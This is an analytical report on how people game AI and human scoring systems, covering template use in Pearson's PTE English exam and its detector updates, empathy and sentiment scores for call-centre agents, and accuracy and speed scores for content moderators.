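This makes new templates valuable. A hypothetical weak writer would score 8 points for an honest essay and 16 for a templated one that goes undetected. At a 58% risk of a zero, the template averages 6.7 points, so the honest essay scores higher on average. With an unlisted template and a 10% risk, the average is 14.4. A candidate who needs a minimum score for a visa may risk the template even at 58%, because a guaranteed 8 points may be no more use to them than zero.

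More than half of the test essays had high template use. Samant and colleagues do not describe the 319 essays as a random sample, so this is weak evidence of how common templates are in the exam.

Human readers often disagree about what counts as templated. In a separate project, two readers judged whether each of 4,000 answers was templated, and they agreed on 77.25%. Each called about 71% of the answers templated, so they would have agreed on 59% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.446. Of the 1,141 answers that the first reader judged not templated, the second called 443 (39%) templated. A candidate who mixes stock phrases with original writing could therefore get a different verdict from a different reader.

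Templates are hard to identify partly because readers often give one the benefit of the doubt the first time and recognise it only after seeing nearly the same words again. Another reason is that good essays also share some phrases, such as "in conclusion", which few teachers would object to.

Candidates who think their score is wrong can ask for a rescore. According to Pearson, two human raters then mark every extended answer again, and a third settles any differences. Pearson does not tell candidates why a score changed, so someone who lost marks for a suspected template may never learn that this was the reason.

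### New templates after every update

After Pearson released the first essay detector, the share of essays it flagged fell steadily. Samant and colleagues doubted that candidates had given up templates, so they read recent answers and followed social media, where people wrote that the "algorithm had changed" and that "PTE banned templates". They found that candidates had switched to templates that were not on the list.

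Pearson added the new texts it found online. It also developed software that compares large numbers of real answers and finds long passages that recur. Detections jumped with each new release of the detector. They then declined until the next release, as word spread and influencers and coaches recommended different templates. Samant and colleagues compare this with spam filtering, where senders also find ways around each new filter. This is an example of adversarial Goodhart, with an unusually clear record of what both sides did.

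Pearson removed the percentages and dates from the published chart to protect proprietary information. A jump could therefore have been from 1% of essays to 2% or from 10% to 40%, and nobody outside the company can tell how long a release stayed effective.

The later jumps make it unlikely that detections fell mainly because people stopped using templates, since a longer list would find little in essays without them. But the size of a jump is not a reliable measure of how many people had switched to new templates, because a longer list also catches old templates that earlier versions missed. Pearson could distinguish new templates from old ones it had missed by running its latest list over essays from earlier months, if it still has them.

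### How coaching spreads a template

A single candidate would struggle to keep up with changes to the detector, because candidates see one writing score that combines the essay with several other tasks, and they must retake the exam to try again. A coach can compare many students' results, and one popular video can reach people in every country where Pearson runs the test.

Coaches can also experiment between exams. Pearson's *Updates to PTE Academic* advertises practice tests scored by the official scoring engine. Pearson's guide for teachers lists mistaken beliefs from past inquiries. One is that if someone completes only two summary tasks on a practice test and gets a high writing score, the result reveals how the real exam works. Pearson answers that skipping tasks distorts the result. Even so, some teachers are evidently using the practice tests to investigate the scoring, as the tutor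 with access to e-rater did.

Test takers want templates because of what depends on their scores. Hughes and Clesham quote a 2020 study of people who took PTE more than once, in which Knoch and colleagues concluded that Australia's requirements encourage learners to use "whatever strategy they perceive to be effective". Pearson funded outside research of this kind, so it had a warning about coaching two years before it released the detector.

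Public templates are the easiest for Pearson to find. According to TOEFL Resources, the tutor's blog, some students pay high fees to well-known coaches for personal templates that the coaches do not publish or give to anyone else. Pearson cannot find these by searching the web, or by comparing answers if nobody else uses the same text. The detector may therefore most affect candidates who can afford only free templates, although no published figures show how many people buy private ones.

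Samant and colleagues also report that makers of online videos increasingly tell candidates that a template alone will not earn a high score. They advise candidates to write about the question, fill the template's gaps with more than single words and check their additions for mistakes. If candidates follow this advice, Pearson has turned some gaming of the test into improvement, because writing several correct sentences about an unfamiliar topic requires real skill in English.

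The evidence for this is weak. Samant and colleagues do not count the videos or say how they chose them, and their employer has an interest in showing that the detector works. Advice can also spread without changing what people write in the exam. Candidates trying to evade the detector would also put more words into the gaps, because this raises the share of words that match no template. A better test would be whether candidates who had this coaching write better on a task that no template fits.

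Coaching companies' products provide some further evidence. E2 Language's *PTE Updates and Enhancements 2025* advertises lessons in "language skills – not templates", so at least one company expects customers to pay for lessons that don't rely on templates. But in March 2026, Image Describer's *PTE Describe Image* (2026) was still offering readers a template billed as the best for the year.

### Human raters from 2024

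Pearson set its detector to penalise only clear cases of template use, so many lighter uses went unpenalised. In 2024 it decided to have people score the content of every answer in two speaking tasks, Describe Image and Retell Lecture, the second of which asks candidates to summarise a short recording. The machine scores the content too, and if the two scores disagree, a senior rater decides. Under this plan, raters also see whether the detector found significant, some, or little to no evidence of gaming. This makes up for the raters' limited knowledge of templates but makes the human check less independent of the machine.

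Pearson tested the arrangement on 998 people before introducing it, without showing raters the detector's evidence. Speaking scores with and without human raters correlated at 0.95. Hughes and Clesham expected scores to change little for honest candidates and for heavy template users whom the detector already caught, and to fall for those in between. The high correlation fits that prediction, but it would also be high if the raters had missed most of the in-between cases, and Pearson gives no separate result for them. *Converting PTE-A scores to IELTS band scores*, a page from IDP IELTS, one of the organisations behind a rival exam, says that the change disrupted preparation methods that often relied on templates.

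On 7 August 2025 Pearson extended human scoring of content to seven of the exam's 22 task types "to better detect copied or unoriginal responses" (Pearson, 2025). *PTE changes 2025* lists them as the essay, two written summaries and four longer speaking tasks. If the human and machine scores differ, a second person decides. For the essay, people also review the structure and the range of language. Software alone still scores pronunciation and fluency, which Pearson presents as protection against raters who might judge a candidate's accent. The seven tasks make up about three quarters of both the speaking and the writing score, based on the weights in the teachers' guide.

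Raters can also penalise a template without recognising it. Under the 2025 scoring rules, an essay made up largely of generic statements gets about 2 of the 6 points for content, whoever wrote the statements. A private template that matches nothing on Pearson's list would therefore still lose marks if a rater sees that the essay barely addresses the question.

Two of the four speaking tasks were new in August 2025. In one, candidates hear three people discuss something for up to three minutes and then have two minutes to summarise it. In the other, they read or hear a description of a situation and respond as they would in it, and the rater judges whether the response achieves its purpose. A memorised opening may help in either task, but candidates cannot memorise in advance who will disagree with whom in the discussion. A year earlier, Hughes and Clesham had called for tasks that resist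 templates, while warning that motivated candidates would eventually learn to game new tasks.

Pearson does not appear to have published any figures on whether template use has fallen since. The coaching company Vision Language Experts asks in the subtitle of its blog post *PTE Templates* whether templates still work after 7 August, which at least shows that customers wanted to know.

A simple before-and-after comparison would also be hard to interpret, because Australia changed its visa thresholds on the same day. The minimum for the Proficient level had been 65 in each skill. It rose to 76 in speaking and 69 in writing, but fell to 58 in listening and 59 in reading. The rise in speaking does not appear to be a correction for memorised answers, because the new minimums match the scores that Pearson found equivalent to a 7 in IELTS, the rival exam, when 1,522 people took both tests. Hughes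 and Clesham attribute the differences between skills to how IELTS scores are distributed, and their study did not measure template use. The higher thresholds still give candidates who need the Proficient level more reason to look for help with speaking and writing, the two skills for which coaches sell templates.

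## Call-centre agents scored on empathy and sentiment

Call-centre agents may be graded by an AI all day, whereas candidates for Pearson's test are graded for about two hours. Employers usually want agents to solve problems and make customers feel well treated, but both are hard to measure from a recording. The software instead checks for sympathetic phrases, a pleasant voice or an improvement in the customer's mood, and some employers use the scores in performance reviews or pay decisions.

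### From three calls to all of them

Supervisors have long listened to only a few of their agents' calls. At a large European financial company, trainers used to pick three calls per agent from about a month's work, either at random or by length, according to *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025). Based on the study's totals, each agent took nearly 200 calls a month, so a trainer heard about one in 65. Trainers and agents both complained that the chosen calls were unrepresentative, and sometimes argued about them.

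Arithmetic supports the complaint. Suppose one in five of an agent's calls goes badly. A random sample of three calls will include no bad ones about half the time, and two or three bad ones about a tenth of the time, so the same agent can look perfect one month and poor the next. In a sample of 200 calls, the share of bad ones will usually fall between 14% and 26%.

Software that scores every call removes most of that luck. *AI in the Workplace Is Already Here* (Bannon, 2023) reports that Chasity Miller, an agent at the American telecoms company Comcast, preferred it for this reason to the manager who used to grade one or two of her calls a week. But if the software deducts 10 points from every call because of an agent's accent, the agent's average will be very precise and still 10 points too low.

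More than 700 call-centre workers in Britain took part in a survey in November 2025. Among agents in telecoms and finance, 81.3% had their voices recorded constantly. This typically included sentiment analysis, software that classes a conversation as positive, negative or neutral. In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) also report that, according to union representatives, sentiment measures could affect variable pay, the part that depends on performance, by up to 40%. Some workers saw their scores drop without explanation. Some call centres let workers ask a manager to review a bad score, and where this was easy, workers seemed to feel less negative about the software.

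At Co-op Legal Services, a British firm, an OpenAI model assesses more than 50 aspects of each call about probate, the legal process of settling a dead person's estate. It gives managers pass and fail scores, according to a Guardian investigation that Bot Mutiny's *Co-op AI Call Monitoring Scores Probate Staff* (2026) summarises. Many callers are recently bereaved, and the firm uses the system partly to find ways for staff to sell more. One worker said it was "different from occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes". The Co-op replied that the AI is a support tool and does not make decisions. The system was only a couple of months old at the time, too new to show how it had changed the calls.

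### Words, voices and the customer's mood

Vendors use the words "sentiment" and "empathy" for different measurements. The simplest software analyses only the agent's words, using a transcript. Cogito, from a Boston company of the same name, analyses tone, pitch and hundreds of other features of how people sound during the call and puts advice on the agent's screen, as TIME describes. Cisco's Webex scores the customer instead, rating their remarks from −100 to +100 and giving more weight to those near the end.

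Agents can adapt to software that scores transcripts by learning phrases, and to software that scores their voice by changing how they speak. A score based on the customer's sentiment is harder to fake, because the agent has to change how someone else talks, and it is closer to what the company wants. But it also depends on why customers call. An agent who spends the day on cancelled flights will probably score worse than one who handles upgrades, even if both do their jobs equally well. If the last few minutes of a call get extra weight, agents may also save good news for the end.

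Agents don't always know what the software measures. Nice, which supplies Comcast's software, had promoted its analysis of pitch and tone. It later told Bannon it no longer used them because they "fail to add meaningful value", and would not explain further. Comcast said it had turned them off because they did not make the scores more accurate. Miller still believed pitch and tone counted, because her supervisor had told her so.

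### A published formula for empathy

Genesys, another large vendor, publishes its formula. By the company's own count, its cloud system managed about 720,000 workers, according to Christl (2023), in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*. An employer can switch on a feature that classes each of an agent's phrases as empathetic, neutral or unhelpful. As Genesys' *Understand agent empathy analysis* explains, the software then calculates:

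empathy score = 100 × (empathetic − unhelpful) / (empathetic + unhelpful)

Neutral phrases have no effect. The first row below is Genesys's own example, and the others follow from the formula.

| Call | Empathetic phrases | Unhelpful phrases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesys's example | 2 | 3 | −20 |
| The same call with five stock sympathies added | 7 | 3 | +40 |
| The same call without the unhelpful phrases | 2 | 0 | +100 |
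| A long call with one slip | 10 | 1 | +82 |
| A call with a single sympathetic phrase | 1 | 0 | +100 |

The five added expressions of sympathy could be sentences such as "I can completely understand why you're so upset", one of Genesys's examples. They raise the score by 60 points but do nothing about the customer's problem. The formula doesn't account for repetition or for whether the agent solved the problem.

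Padding a call with empathetic phrases has less effect as the score rises. An agent who has used three unhelpful phrases would need 27 empathetic ones to reach +80. Avoiding unhelpful phrases is much easier. An agent who says one kind thing and otherwise sticks to neutral language gets full marks, while one who comforts an angry customer ten times over half an hour and loses patience once gets 82.

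One phrase on the unhelpful list is "There is nothing we can do", which is sometimes true. Suppose a customer wants a free repair under a warranty that expired last year. An agent who says "I'm sorry to hear about your problem" and then "There is nothing we can do" scores 0. If the agent instead promises to look into it, and the software classes the promise as neutral, the agent scores 100. The customer then waits for a call that cannot help.

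The agent could also say "Sorry that we couldn't help you", which Genesys lists as empathetic. That would be honest and also score 100. Many customers would prefer it to the blunter version, so a score that encourages agents to soften a refusal may well achieve part of its purpose. But the same score also rewards the false promise.

This shows what the formula rewards, not that agents have done these things. Genesys suggests using the scores for coaching and quality checks, and to reward agents with "exceptional empathy skills". Christl, who studied the documentation of this and similar software, found it unclear how employers actually use it. But according to USC Annenberg, Cox Communications and the outsourcing company Teleperformance include AI empathy scores in performance reviews.

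### What agents do about it

The best experimental evidence on cheating in call centres predates this software. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) studied telephone solicitors whose pay depended partly on how many people they reported as having agreed to a request. The company checked by phoning some of those people back, and the researchers varied how much checking the workers experienced. A significant fraction of the workers made more false claims when there seemed to be less checking, but a substantial proportion did not change their behaviour. How workers reacted was related to how well they thought their employer treated them.

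This supports two earlier points, that audits deter some people and that others behave well without them. It is weaker evidence about scoring software, because the solicitors' employer asked the one person who knew whether the agreement was real, which is close to checking the target directly. An AI grader checks every call, but only for a proxy, so it can still give agents a reason to recite sympathies.

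The clearest accounts of agents tailoring their speech to the software come from Bannon's interviews. Miller said that Comcast's system rewarded words such as "ambassador" and "superfast", and the phrase "let me summarize everything we did today". She used them easily and scored very highly, but told Bannon, "I don't think I'm a better performer." She said that many experienced colleagues "aren't saying the magic words".

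She also claimed that the AI scored even an insult well if her voice rose at the end of the sentence. If Comcast had already turned off pitch and tone, her rising voice had no effect, and her words alone could explain the score. Some of Pearson's candidates put on British accents for a similarly doubtful reason. Agents can change how they speak to customers to suit a scoring rule that does not exist.

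Lise Hildebrand Stern, who worked for another American telecoms company, Spectrum, said the software marked her down for leaving out keywords she was never able to identify, while a supervisor who listened to her calls told her she was doing really well. She left after nine months. Spectrum's parent company said that sentiment was only one part of its reviews and that employees also received human input. A former Comcast agent with a Filipino accent had ranked in the top 100 for four years in a row, but her scores fell below the required level after the AI arrived. Neither woman seems to have gamed the scoring. If their accounts are right, their scores fell although their work was as good as before.

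These accounts come from a few people whom a reporter chose to interview, so they show that some agents adapt to the software but not how many do. In 2023, the Communications Workers of America, a union, and researchers from Cornell and McMaster universities surveyed nearly 3,000 of the union's call-centre members. Salaam reports in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce* that most respondents said automated feedback tools had a negative effect on stress. Similar shares said the tools did not make work fairer or easier and did not improve customer service.

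The union was campaigning for limits on such tools, and the survey recorded agents' opinions of the service rather than the service customers received. Even so, the answers showed that tools for finding information and for training improved agents' job satisfaction. Salaam also reports complaints that some prompts recommend solutions that break company policy, so agents can be disciplined for following them.

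A smaller version of this happened at HomeServe, an American home-repair company whose AI assistant penalised agents for leaving out required words. The assistant told Johnathan Bragg, one of the company's best salespeople, that a caller wanted to sign up for a repair plan. The caller had a burst water pipe and was already furious, and he got angrier when Bragg repeated the line the assistant suggested. Bannon reports that the company planned to have the assistant grade agents as well. Agents who expected a bad mark for ignoring a suggestion would have even more reason to read it out.

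Call-centre agents can fall into routine displays of warmth even without an AI grader. A former Comcast agent told Fortune (2016) that the company's empathy script sounded false. According to TMCnet, the linguist Hultgren found that agents clearly preferred using a customer's name to other ways of building rapport. She attributed this to their targets for call length and number of calls, since saying a name takes less time than asking how the customer liked a jacket. Adding a friendliness score to such targets gives agents even more reason to choose the quickest way to show friendliness.

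There are few direct measurements of how agents game sentiment scores. Pearson could count templates in its candidates' essays, but there seems to be no similar count of stock sympathetic phrases in calls before and after an employer ties pay to an empathy score. The recordings already exist, so a company could count these phrases and compare the number with how often customers called back about the same problem.

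### Cogito's prompts

Cogito is a milder case because it shows agents what to change while they are still on the call. When TIME's reporter tried it with an executive playing a frustrated customer, the software displayed a message that the reporter was speaking too slowly. The message vanished when the reporter sped up, but another soon appeared, with advice to finish the thought and ask an open question. Later, a pink heart appeared with a suggestion to think about how the customer was feeling.

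The insurer MetLife used Cogito's software with 1,500 agents. After each call, the software totalled the agent's alerts for a supervisor, and it notified the supervisor if the agent minimised the program's window. In a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald, some agents said they had struggled to work out how to stop the "empathy" alert. Cogito said the alert responds to differences in tone between agent and caller and encourages the agent to mirror the customer's mood. An agent who experiments until the alert stops may have learned to listen better, or only what tone of voice avoids it.

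Most of the agents who spoke to reporters liked Cogito or found it mildly annoying. One told TIME that it had helped her slow down, and another that it had nearly halved her average call time. MetLife said the data did not count in employee reviews, so its agents would have had less reason to perform for the software than those at Comcast, who said their raises and promotions depended on the scores. MetLife reported a 13% rise in customer satisfaction and a 3.5% improvement in how often agents solved a problem on the first call. It credited the software for both, but neither report mentions a comparison group.

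Ashley Moore, a MetLife employee who liked the software, had used it for about a year when her boyfriend noticed that she spoke more directly at home, without the "extra fluff". Nobody was scoring her there, so the change had evidently become a habit. Whether it made her better at her job depends on whether her customers preferred the more direct style.

### When a trainer passes on the feedback

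The best evidence that AI scoring can improve calls comes from Fouarge and colleagues' study of one company. Its software labelled the topic of every call, measured how long the agent spoke or put the customer on hold, and picked out certain kinds of words. Trainers saw the results and decided what to pass on in their regular one-to-one sessions with agents, who never had direct access to the data.

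Trainers for two teams got the data in May 2023, followed by trainers for two more in July and a fifth in November. This let the researchers compare agents whose trainers had the data with those whose trainers did not. Calls became about 10% shorter, or roughly 60 seconds in the researchers' preferred estimate. They shortened by 131 seconds for agents in their first few months and by 41 seconds for more experienced agents.

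The training aimed to bring handling time, the company's most important performance measure, below 600 seconds. The evidence suggests that calls got shorter mostly because agents knew more, though they could also have met the goal by rushing customers off the phone. More than a third of the time saved was time on hold, when agents look things up or ask a colleague. The largest savings were on the longest average times, and newer agents made especially large gains on topics they had previously found difficult.

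Customers' ratings rose by about 5%, so service quality seems to have held, but the evidence for an improvement is weak. Chance alone could produce a rise that large up to one time in ten, and customers rated only about 7% of calls, often because they were very pleased or very annoyed. The company did not measure how often agents solved problems, because agents eventually resolved almost every query. A query that took two calls would presumably still count as resolved.

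One of the improvements, a drop in hedges such as "maybe" and "I think", is harder to judge. The software treats hedges as flaws because they can undermine a customer's confidence, and experienced agents used them about 10% less after the new training. This is an improvement if the agents had become surer of the pension rules, but an agent who stops saying "I think" while still unsure only sounds better informed. The study did not check whether the answers were right.

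Showing agents their own scores has produced less clear results. In a field experiment at an American software company, a model predicted each customer's satisfaction from the transcript and from features such as interruptions and call length. Some agents could see their predicted ratings on a daily dashboard, and others could also see their team's average. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study* that offering the dashboard had little overall effect. Agents who chose to look at it improved, but those whose dashboard included the team average improved less.

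Agents who look at a dashboard may differ from those who don't. A larger problem is that the researchers measured improvement with the model's own predictions. If an agent stopped interrupting people and the predicted rating rose, customers may have been happier, or the agent may only have changed something the model uses to predict ratings. The European study is more convincing partly because its ratings came from customers, although few of them gave one.

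### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The reasons include the imbalance of power between employer and employee and doubts about whether such systems work.

According to UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock*, the Act's ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body, such as their face, voice or way of walking. It therefore prohibits software that detects an agent's mood from the sound of their voice, but not software that looks for positive and negative language in written text.

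In *How does the EU emotion AI ban affect customer sentiment analysis*, Genesys says the ban does not apply to its sentiment and empathy scores because they analyse the language in transcripts and use no biometric data. This is plausible, because the formula would give the same score to the same words in a typed chat. But this is a vendor's reading of the law, and UC Today's examples of permitted text are support tickets and chat logs, whereas the transcript of a phone call is made from a recording of someone's voice.

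Nice and Comcast had stopped scoring pitch and tone by early 2023, two years before the ban took effect, so the change can't be counted as compliance. But the ban also pushes European employers towards scoring words, which agents can memorise more easily than a new way of speaking.

The law firm Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that the Act does not make clear whether the software itself has to infer the emotion. If software detects a smile and a person concludes that somebody is happy, the software may or may not count as an emotion recognition system. The call-centre equivalent would be a dashboard that reports a flat voice and leaves the supervisor to conclude that the agent is bored. Cogito's speedometer, which only shows that someone is talking too fast, looks easier to defend than an alert about empathy.

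The EU AI Act's workplace ban covers employees, so companies may still analyse a customer's voice, but they must tell people when they use an emotion recognition system. CX Today expects many call centres to struggle with this duty. *EU AI Act Spotlight on Emotional Recognition Systems in the Workplace* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, describes a hypothetical sales team whose software detects a customer's willingness to buy, and warns that it could also pick up the sentiment of the employee on the same call.

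This ban doesn't protect an agent in the EU whose employer scores only words, however badly the score fits the job. Pannini and Benassi expect more from another part of the Act, which from December 2027 will require human oversight when algorithms manage workers. Britain has no equivalent law, so employers there still decide whether an agent can have a manager listen to a badly scored call.

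## Content moderators scored on accuracy and speed

Content moderators decide whether posts on a social media platform break its rules. Their bad marks usually come from a person they can argue with, and former moderators at Facebook's outsourcing contractors say they argued a lot. Human auditors graded these moderators, so their case is mainly a comparison for AI grading. But software could produce the same kind of score, and platforms have begun to give AI some of the auditors' tasks.

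### How agreement becomes a score

A moderator's quality score is the share of checked decisions that match a reference answer. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) describes how this worked at a site in Phoenix, Arizona, that Cognizant ran for Facebook. A typical moderator there made about 1,500 decisions a week, and Facebook picked 50 or 60 of them at random. A Cognizant auditor, who earned a dollar an hour more than the moderator, then judged the same posts, and Facebook staff checked some of the auditor's answers. Moderators who scored below 95% could lose their jobs.

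In Dublin, where the contractor was CPL, a former moderator told The Irish Times that the company had raised the accuracy requirement from 95% to 98%. Auditors there typically checked 200 to 250 of each moderator's decisions a month, so a moderator could make only four or five mistakes. According to Input's summary of a VICE News report, the auditors were moderators with above-average quality scores. The auditors who supplied the reference answers had therefore got the job partly by agreeing with earlier auditors.

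Luck affects moderators' scores too, as it did when trainers judged call-centre agents on three calls a month. A moderator who would agree with the auditor on 97% of all posts still has nearly a one-in-four chance of scoring below 95% on a weekly sample of 55 posts.

Moderators also had to choose the right reason for removing a post. Chris Gray, who worked for CPL, told The Irish Times that he might know he had to delete an execution video but not whether to file it under terrorism, graphic violence or support for a terrorist organisation. The wrong choice counted as a mistake even though the video came down regardless. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a trade association guide, points out that the harm from mistakes varies greatly. Accidentally banning a long-inactive user matters less than banning a company that needs the platform every day, but a plain percentage counts the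 two mistakes equally.

Moderators are supposed to apply the platform's rules correctly, but they are scored on whether an auditor agrees with them. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," said a Phoenix moderator whom Newton calls Miguel. If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, he explained, his decision counted as correct. Facebook's check on the auditors could catch some of these shared mistakes, but it covered only part of an already small sample. Unlike a line call in tennis, which cameras can settle, whether a post is a joke or a threat can usually be checked only by asking a better-informed reader.

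### Getting the point back

Moderators could appeal when they were marked wrong, which they called "getting the point back". Gray said he was flagged for about one mistake a week and spent the week trying to reverse it. "You're not focused on your work, you're focused on justifying your decisions," he said in The Irish Times' *Life as a Facebook moderator*. His auditor had reason to resist, because other auditors checked the auditor's decisions too. The two once argued about whether a baby in a photograph was dead, which determined whether the image broke the rules. Gray lost the argument, and the image went back up.

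Other moderators won appeals more often. Clifford Jeudy, who moderated for Cognizant in Tampa, estimates in NYU Stern's 2020 report *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* that he got two thirds of his errors overturned. At that rate, a moderator with six errors in 100 decisions would go from 94% to 98%. Either the auditors were often wrong the first time or they gave in to people who kept arguing. Correcting an auditor's mistake makes the score more accurate, but if auditors give in to persistence alone, the score partly measures persistence.

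One Phoenix auditor told Newton that moderators had tried five or six times in a year to intimidate him into changing a ruling, and that some had waited for him at his car. He began bringing a gun to work. Cognizant later made appeals harder by requiring a policy specialist to approve each one before it reached the auditor.

Predicting the auditor's answer was safer. "You're trying to second-guess the system," Gray said. This is harmless if the auditor applies the rules correctly, since the predicted answer is then also the right one, but it does harm when the moderator knows more than the auditor. Valera Zaicev, who reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics for CPL, said that his team leaders and trainers did not know the region's slurs or dangerous organisations. If the auditors knew as little, a moderator who recognised an obscure slur had a reason to leave it up.

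A whole site can also agree on the wrong rule. Three former Phoenix moderators told Newton that a team leader invented a test for erotic asphyxiation because Facebook's standards did not explicitly cover it. Images of choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the person's skin. Moderators who followed this test would keep their points as long as the auditors used it too, even if Facebook would have judged the images differently.

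These accounts come from a few dozen people at most, several of whom were suing or considering it. Nobody appears to have counted how often moderators changed a decision to suit an auditor. The one check from outside the scoring system came in 2017, when the news organisation ProPublica asked Facebook to explain 49 decisions, mostly about posts that ProPublica's readers considered hate speech. Facebook admitted mistakes in 22 of them (45%). Readers had sent in these cases because they looked wrong, so this figure is not an estimate of the overall error rate.

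### Fifteen to twenty seconds a post

Facebook said it told its contractors not to set speed targets, but former moderators described pressure to work fast. Gray told NYU Stern that team leaders expected 600 to 800 decisions in a shift. In Phoenix there was no formal quota, but managers asked Miguel to explain himself when his daily total, which could reach 400, fell into the 200s. Zaicev said his target rose from 60 to 80 posts a day to 350, and that moderators under such pressure tended to leave up posts that perhaps should have come down.

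The most detailed research on what moderators do under this pressure comes from India. For *To let content be or not be* (New Media & Society, 2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 commercial moderators in depth about how they made decisions, and watched moderators work through screen-sharing. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), the moderators routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, as many as Miguel handled in a week. They had 15 to 20 seconds for each item, and platforms expected at least 95% accuracy.

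The researchers found that moderators often chose whatever took the least time. In *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed*, an article about the study, Chatterjee and colleagues describe a 28-year-old who moderated audio for an Indian platform. She could remove a post or end a live stream in two steps, but needed four to make a post less visible. She said she would never recommend the four-step option because of the time it took. She skipped posts that needed it, so content such as impersonations often stayed up until another moderator dealt with it. On some platforms, moderators were more likely to remove such posts. The pressure to save time could therefore make moderation too lenient or too harsh, depending on which option was quickest.

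If each of the two extra steps takes two seconds, together they take about a fifth of the 19 seconds that a moderator who takes no breaks has for each item. That gives moderators a strong reason to avoid the steps, and the accuracy score may give them little reason to use them. If auditors sample only completed decisions, a skipped post never enters the sample, so a moderator could skip every slow case and still score 100%. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that people shift effort towards whatever their employer measures best. A computer can count every decision a moderator completes, while the auditors in Phoenix checked about one in 27.

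Moderators also saved time by relying on software. One moderator's supervisor had told her to make sure that no words highlighted in yellow remained on a profile. The researchers watched her delete the words without considering the context, though judging context was one reason for employing a person. This was hardly gaming on her part, because her employer had itself replaced the target with a proxy. Other moderators condensed long guidelines into short lists of dos and don'ts they could apply quickly.

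Sixteen interviews can reveal such shortcuts but not how common they are. The study also had no comparison group with lower targets, so it cannot separate the effects of speed targets, accuracy scores and insecure jobs. One freelancer's work group received a message that people who couldn't meet the targets could leave. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report for the German development agency based on more than 35 expert interviews, likewise says that speed and accuracy measurements can trigger warnings or removal from the job. Platforms could test part of the explanation by cutting the four-step option to two steps and seeing whether moderators use it more.

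### Where AI supplies the answers

By 2026, AI had taken over several tasks related to quality scoring, but no company seems to have published an account of scoring an individual moderator solely by an AI's answer.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform grades both human moderators and large language models against a set of posts labelled by experts, called the Golden Set. An AI program selects new posts for the experts to label, giving priority to those least like the ones already in the set, so that the experts spend their limited time on kinds of posts the set does not yet cover.

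Pinterest measures moderators' agreement with one another separately from their agreement with experts. If moderators agree with one another but not with the experts, they are probably all making the same mistake, as Miguel and his auditor did with the heroin post. The experts could still be wrong, but Pinterest doesn't have to treat moderators' agreement with one another as proof that they are right.

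Pinterest also now uses a language model instead of people to estimate how much of the content on its site breaks the rules. It used to take the majority vote of three human moderators, and the change cut the cost by a factor of more than 30. People still check a random sample of the model's daily labels, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026).

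TikTok uses AI labels to train its automatic filters and to monitor how common problematic videos are. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labels reduced human labelling work by 27% for sexually suggestive videos, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotions. If the AI is unsure about one 26-word rule on revealing clothing, it can consult a version of nearly 1,000 words, which is too long for a moderator to read in 20 seconds.

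*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a proposal closer to grading moderators, in which a language model would check their written decisions for vague reasoning, misunderstandings and an unprofessional tone. Facebook's owner, Meta, may have fewer moderators to grade. In March 2026 it was planning to use fewer outside moderators and more AI, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

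### Jodel's control tasks

Jodel, an app for anonymous posts to people nearby, has volunteer moderators who allow or block posts that other users have reported. Some of the posts they see are control tasks, which already have a reference answer. According to Jodel's *How is "Correct percentage" being calculated?*, a moderator's score is based on the last 20 control tasks, weighted equally. Each miss lowers the score by five percentage points and counts until the moderator has completed another 20 control tasks.

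TSPA's guide calls this method reverse quality sampling and says the test posts must look exactly like ordinary ones. If moderators could recognise the test posts, they could work carefully only on those.

Jodel's help pages give different accounts of where the answers to control tasks come from. The page on scoring says headquarters sets the tasks. An older page, Jodel's *Quick Guide to Moderation*, says a post becomes a control task if the moderators who see it unanimously allow or block it. The rest of the team then judges the same post. Those who agree with the majority earn points called karma, and those who disagree fall in the rankings. The guide defines a correct decision as one that matches the majority of trusted moderators, and also mentions "algorithmic approval", which it does not explain.

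Suppose a volunteer under the older system reads a post as a veiled threat against a neighbour but expects the other moderators to take it as a joke. If she blocks it and it is a control task that everyone else allowed, she loses five points. If she allows it, she probably keeps her score, and the neighbour bears the risk. Since she can't tell which posts are control tasks, the safest way to protect her score is to vote the way she expects the majority to vote on every post.

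Requiring a unanimous vote reduces this problem, because moderators mostly reach one on easy posts, where an honest judgement and a prediction of the majority usually give the same answer. But a unanimous vote is weaker evidence once moderators start predicting one another. If three moderators each wrongly allow a certain kind of threat one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together only one time in 1,000. If they all vote for what they think the others will say, they could all be wrong as often as one time in ten, and their mistake then becomes the answer that the next moderator has to match. Headquarters can break this cycle by choosing control tasks that the majority tends to get wrong.

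If an AI's label replaced the majority's answer, moderators would have a reason to predict the AI instead. Suppose the AI is wrong about one post in ten. A moderator who judges every post correctly would score 90% and miss a 95% threshold, while one who copies the AI would score 100% and repeat all its mistakes. TikTok's best labelling system was right about 96% of test videos in the poor-quality category but only 78.4% in the clickbait category. Against those clickbait labels, a flawless moderator would score about 78%. (About half of the test videos broke the rules, so the figure would differ in an ordinary queue.)

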